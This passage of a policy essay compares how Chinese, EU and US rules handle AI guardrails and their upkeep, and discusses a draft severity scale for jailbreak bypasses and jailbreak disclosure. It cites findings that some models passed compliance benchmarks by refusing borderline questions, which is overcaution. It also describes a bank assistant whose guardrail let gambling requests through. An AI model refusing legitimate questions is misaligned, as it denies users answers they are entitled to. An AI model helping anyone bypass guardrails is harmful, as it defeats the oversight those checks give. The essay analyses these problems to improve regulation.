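The 31 risks fall into five groups: breaches of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical or financial information. The keyword library has to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-value risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so the provider can choose the other 7,500 freely.

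The standard also sets pass marks. Staff check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions by hand, and software checks at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers in each check must be free of all 31 risks. Staff also test the model on at least 300 questions from each refusal bank. It should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is meant to refuse and at most 5% of those it is meant to answer. The bank of questions it should answer covers subjects such as Chinese history, customs, ethnicity, gender and health, where a cautious developer might block everything.

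The limit on wrong refusals is the best part of the standard, because without it a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* and found that some had high compliance because they refused ambiguous or borderline questions.

However, the pass marks are a poor measure of guardrails. A note in the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so the 90% applies to the main model without an output filter. Providers must also check users' input with keywords, classifiers or other means, but the standard doesn't limit how much these checks may miss. It also sets no update interval for classification models, which usually take more work to update than a word list.

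The standard is officially optional. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it a recommended standard. Most of its numbers, including every update interval, come from an appendix marked "for reference", though the 90% pass mark is also in the main text. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), however, says providers must satisfy the standard. China's filing system helps reconcile the two descriptions, because providers must pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public, and the standard supports that process. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the May 2024 draft, Bit Wise expected that the standard might become binding in practice.

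CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because China's AI companies compete fiercely and release new models rapidly. Bit Wise adds that developers run the tests themselves, almost never hire an outside agency, and could fake some of the documents. But the authorities also test models before release. According to the Chinese technology company NetEase, provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the draft did. NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

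Sangfor, whose guardrail let gambling requests through at a bank in 2026, helped draft the standard. The standard would not have closed that gap. Its list of 31 risks does not mention gambling, which would fall under "other content prohibited by laws", so a provider could meet every minimum without a single keyword or test question about betting.

The provisions that set no numbers might have helped more. Providers must accept complaints from users, repeat their safety assessment after important model updates, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. These employees follow changes in national policy and analyse complaints, and either task could reveal a new kind of request. China is also preparing a mandatory standard for applications of AI agents, according to *Boiling the Frog*.

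### What European and American laws require

Laws combine four duties in different ways. If the bank had a duty to have a guardrail, it would meet that duty on the day it installed one. If it also had to update the guardrail, it would have to keep working on it, for example by adding the gambling category. A duty to report failures would require the bank to tell a regulator about the betting tips. To prove that the guardrail works, the bank would need test results that an outsider can check.

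The European Union's AI Act imposes strong monitoring duties only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring as an example. An assistant that explains charges and cancels payments probably isn't high-risk, but the bank would face these duties if the assistant also decided who gets a loan.

Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the Commission until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a template for the plan. Banks can build this monitoring of credit systems into their existing procedures under financial law. Deployers will have to monitor the systems too, keep logs for at least six months, and inform the supplier and the authorities of risks, according to AI Act Service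 Desk's *Article 26*.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as credit assessment, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

The rules for developers of general-purpose models already apply. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, document tests in which people attack them, and reduce "systemic risks", as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must also report serious incidents. They can show compliance in other ways or by following a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to reassess their safety framework at least once a year.

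Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

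A company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission if it thinks the developer has broken these rules. The grounds include missing technical documentation and poor cybersecurity. A sudden rise in false alarms after an update isn't among them, so the bank would have to rely on its contract.

American states have moved ahead of the federal government. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the New York and Illinois laws in this table:

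| Law | Takes effect | Applies to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, review it every year, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| SB 243, California | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm that refers users in crisis to help; report to the state every year from July 2027 |
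| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

SB 243 comes closest to requiring a guardrail. Under it, an operator can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing harmful content about suicide. The law sets no schedule for updating the protocol, but users harmed by a violation can sue, which gives operators a reason to keep it current. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, which would include the bank's. SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on plans and incident reports. Only the Illinois law adds outside audits, and nobody can judge their value before the first ones in 2028.

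The frontier laws deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons. None of the laws in the table would require anyone to add a gambling category to the bank's policy. Financial regulators may still hold the bank responsible for what its assistant tells customers, but the bank would have to notice the missing category itself.

### Fixed numbers or results

A regulator can easily check a rule with fixed numbers, because an inspector can count 10,000 keywords and look up the date of the last change. But a provider can satisfy the inspector by adding 50 misspellings each week, even if they catch nothing new. Keyword rules also tend to block harmless messages, and a longer list may block more of them.

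Fixed intervals can also be too long or too short. Sangfor found about 7.5 new threats a month in the spring of 2026, so a monthly deadline would leave some of them unaddressed for weeks. A small service with the same few hundred users every month may have no new rules to add. In June, August and September 2026, Anthropic changed what Fable's guardrails block, so an annual audit in May would have covered none of these versions.

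Even under the Chinese pass marks, which measure results, a model can pass by luck. A model that refuses 7% of the questions it should answer has about a one in ten chance of staying within the 5% limit on a sample of 300. A provider that runs its own tests can draw another sample if the model fails.

Duties that specify an outcome adapt better. The AI Act's monitoring rule doesn't mention keywords or classifiers, so it will still make sense if deployers switch to a method nobody uses today. A company could also meet it by closing a serious gap in two days and leaving a trivial one for two months.

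Regulators still have to check the outcome. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's unit for evaluating models has 36 staff. Member states will do most of the enforcement of the rules for high-risk systems. Gao reports that only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their central contact point was by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

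Experts disagree over what counts as a violation, and more staff would not remove that disagreement. Cui and colleagues had three legal experts independently judge answers to 249 questions. Their agreement score was 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A language model used as a judge saves labour but can miss violations. One small model working alone caught 13 of the 22 answers that a majority of the experts considered non-compliant, while a panel of three models that had learned from experts' corrections caught 21. Automated inspection can therefore work, but someone has to validate the judges first.

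A better rule would require the bank to measure how well its guardrails work but let it choose how to improve them. Every month, the bank could be required to label a random sample of allowed and blocked messages and report both error rates and the number of messages checked. It would also record how many days passed between the first report of a gap and the fix. An inspector could relabel part of the sample to check the bank's labels. Adding 50 misspelled keywords would not improve any of these figures. A company might avoid looking for gaps if finding one starts a deadline, so the random sample should be compulsory.

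### Sharing tools, tests and warnings

Thousands of deployers need to detect threats and self-harm, and it makes little sense for each to build its own classifier. OpenAI spent months working with ROOST, which shares open safety tools, to find out what developers needed from the gpt-oss-safeguard model and to test it. Anyone can use and modify the model for free. ROOST also runs a community in which safety teams exchange test results and advice on using open models.

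A deployer who uses a free model still has to do the work a vendor would usually do. The bank writes its own policy, so nobody at OpenAI or ROOST will notice that the policy lacks a gambling category. The maintainers of open tools also have few legal duties. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency rules (Osborne Clarke, 2026). This exemption is sensible because volunteers might otherwise stop publishing their tools, but even a popular tool may have nobody who is obliged to maintain it.

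Deployers can also share tests. Cui and colleagues took 2,100 of their questions from a public collection by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the Chinese standard. The industry group MLCommons has published an early version of a common test of how well AI systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, described in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. A group of banks could share a private set of questions and replace part of it every few months to keep the questions out of training data.

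Information about new threats spreads less evenly. The Frontier Model Forum runs a system for sharing it among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Smaller companies have to wait until a member updates its product or publishes something.

### A common scale for bypasses

Outside researchers who find a way past a guardrail have little influence over how the developer responds. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release.

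The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting could settle some of these disputes. It covers bypasses of cybersecurity guardrails and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a bypass on the four criteria described earlier and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. A bypass that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

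The level therefore depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it could reward a developer for waiting until competitors' models catch up.

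A common scale would help most if developers attached deadlines to its levels. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It hasn't published deadlines for the lower levels. The draft also doesn't prevent developers from scoring bypasses of their own guardrails, which they have a reason to score low. An independent assessor would make the levels more credible.

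The scale isn't much use for the bank's betting requests, since customers who ask ordinary questions haven't bypassed anything. The bank could rank its own gaps on a simpler scale, based on how much money a customer could lose, how many requests arrive each day and whether staff can reverse the damage. A gap that lets the assistant send money to a stranger would rank above one that lets it give betting tips.

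### What small deployers can afford

A credit union whose assistant receives 500 messages a day might have one employee looking after it part-time. Computing would be a small part of the total cost. If a model checks every message against 5,000 tokens of policy, it reads 2.5 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that costs about $90 a year, plus a little for the verdicts. Renting a GPU around the clock at $3 an hour would cost about $26,000 a year, so a deployer of this size should pay per request.

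The credit union doesn't have the staff time for a full set of tests. Writing the 3,000 questions in the Chinese standard would take 150 hours at three minutes each, before any monthly updates. Sampling real traffic doesn't solve the problem either. The employee can read 100 allowed messages a week in about half an hour, but if the guardrail misses as much as in the bank's example, she will find one miss every five weeks, which is far too few to tell whether the guardrail is getting worse.

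Ten credit unions that agreed on one written policy could pool their samples and find about two misses a week, but they would have to remove customers' details from the examples they exchange. A trade association or their common software supplier could employ one person to maintain the policy and the tests for all of them. Each credit union would still have to check its own products and permissions, because the shared tests wouldn't cover a function that only one of them offers.

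A small deployer can also reduce the upkeep by letting the assistant do less. If the credit union's assistant only answers questions from a fixed set of help pages and passes everything else to staff, a new kind of request is more likely to reach a person than to get a bad answer. If the assistant can't cancel payments, nobody has to test and update rules for cancellations. Customers lose some convenience, but the credit union can add functions one at a time when it has someone to maintain their checks.
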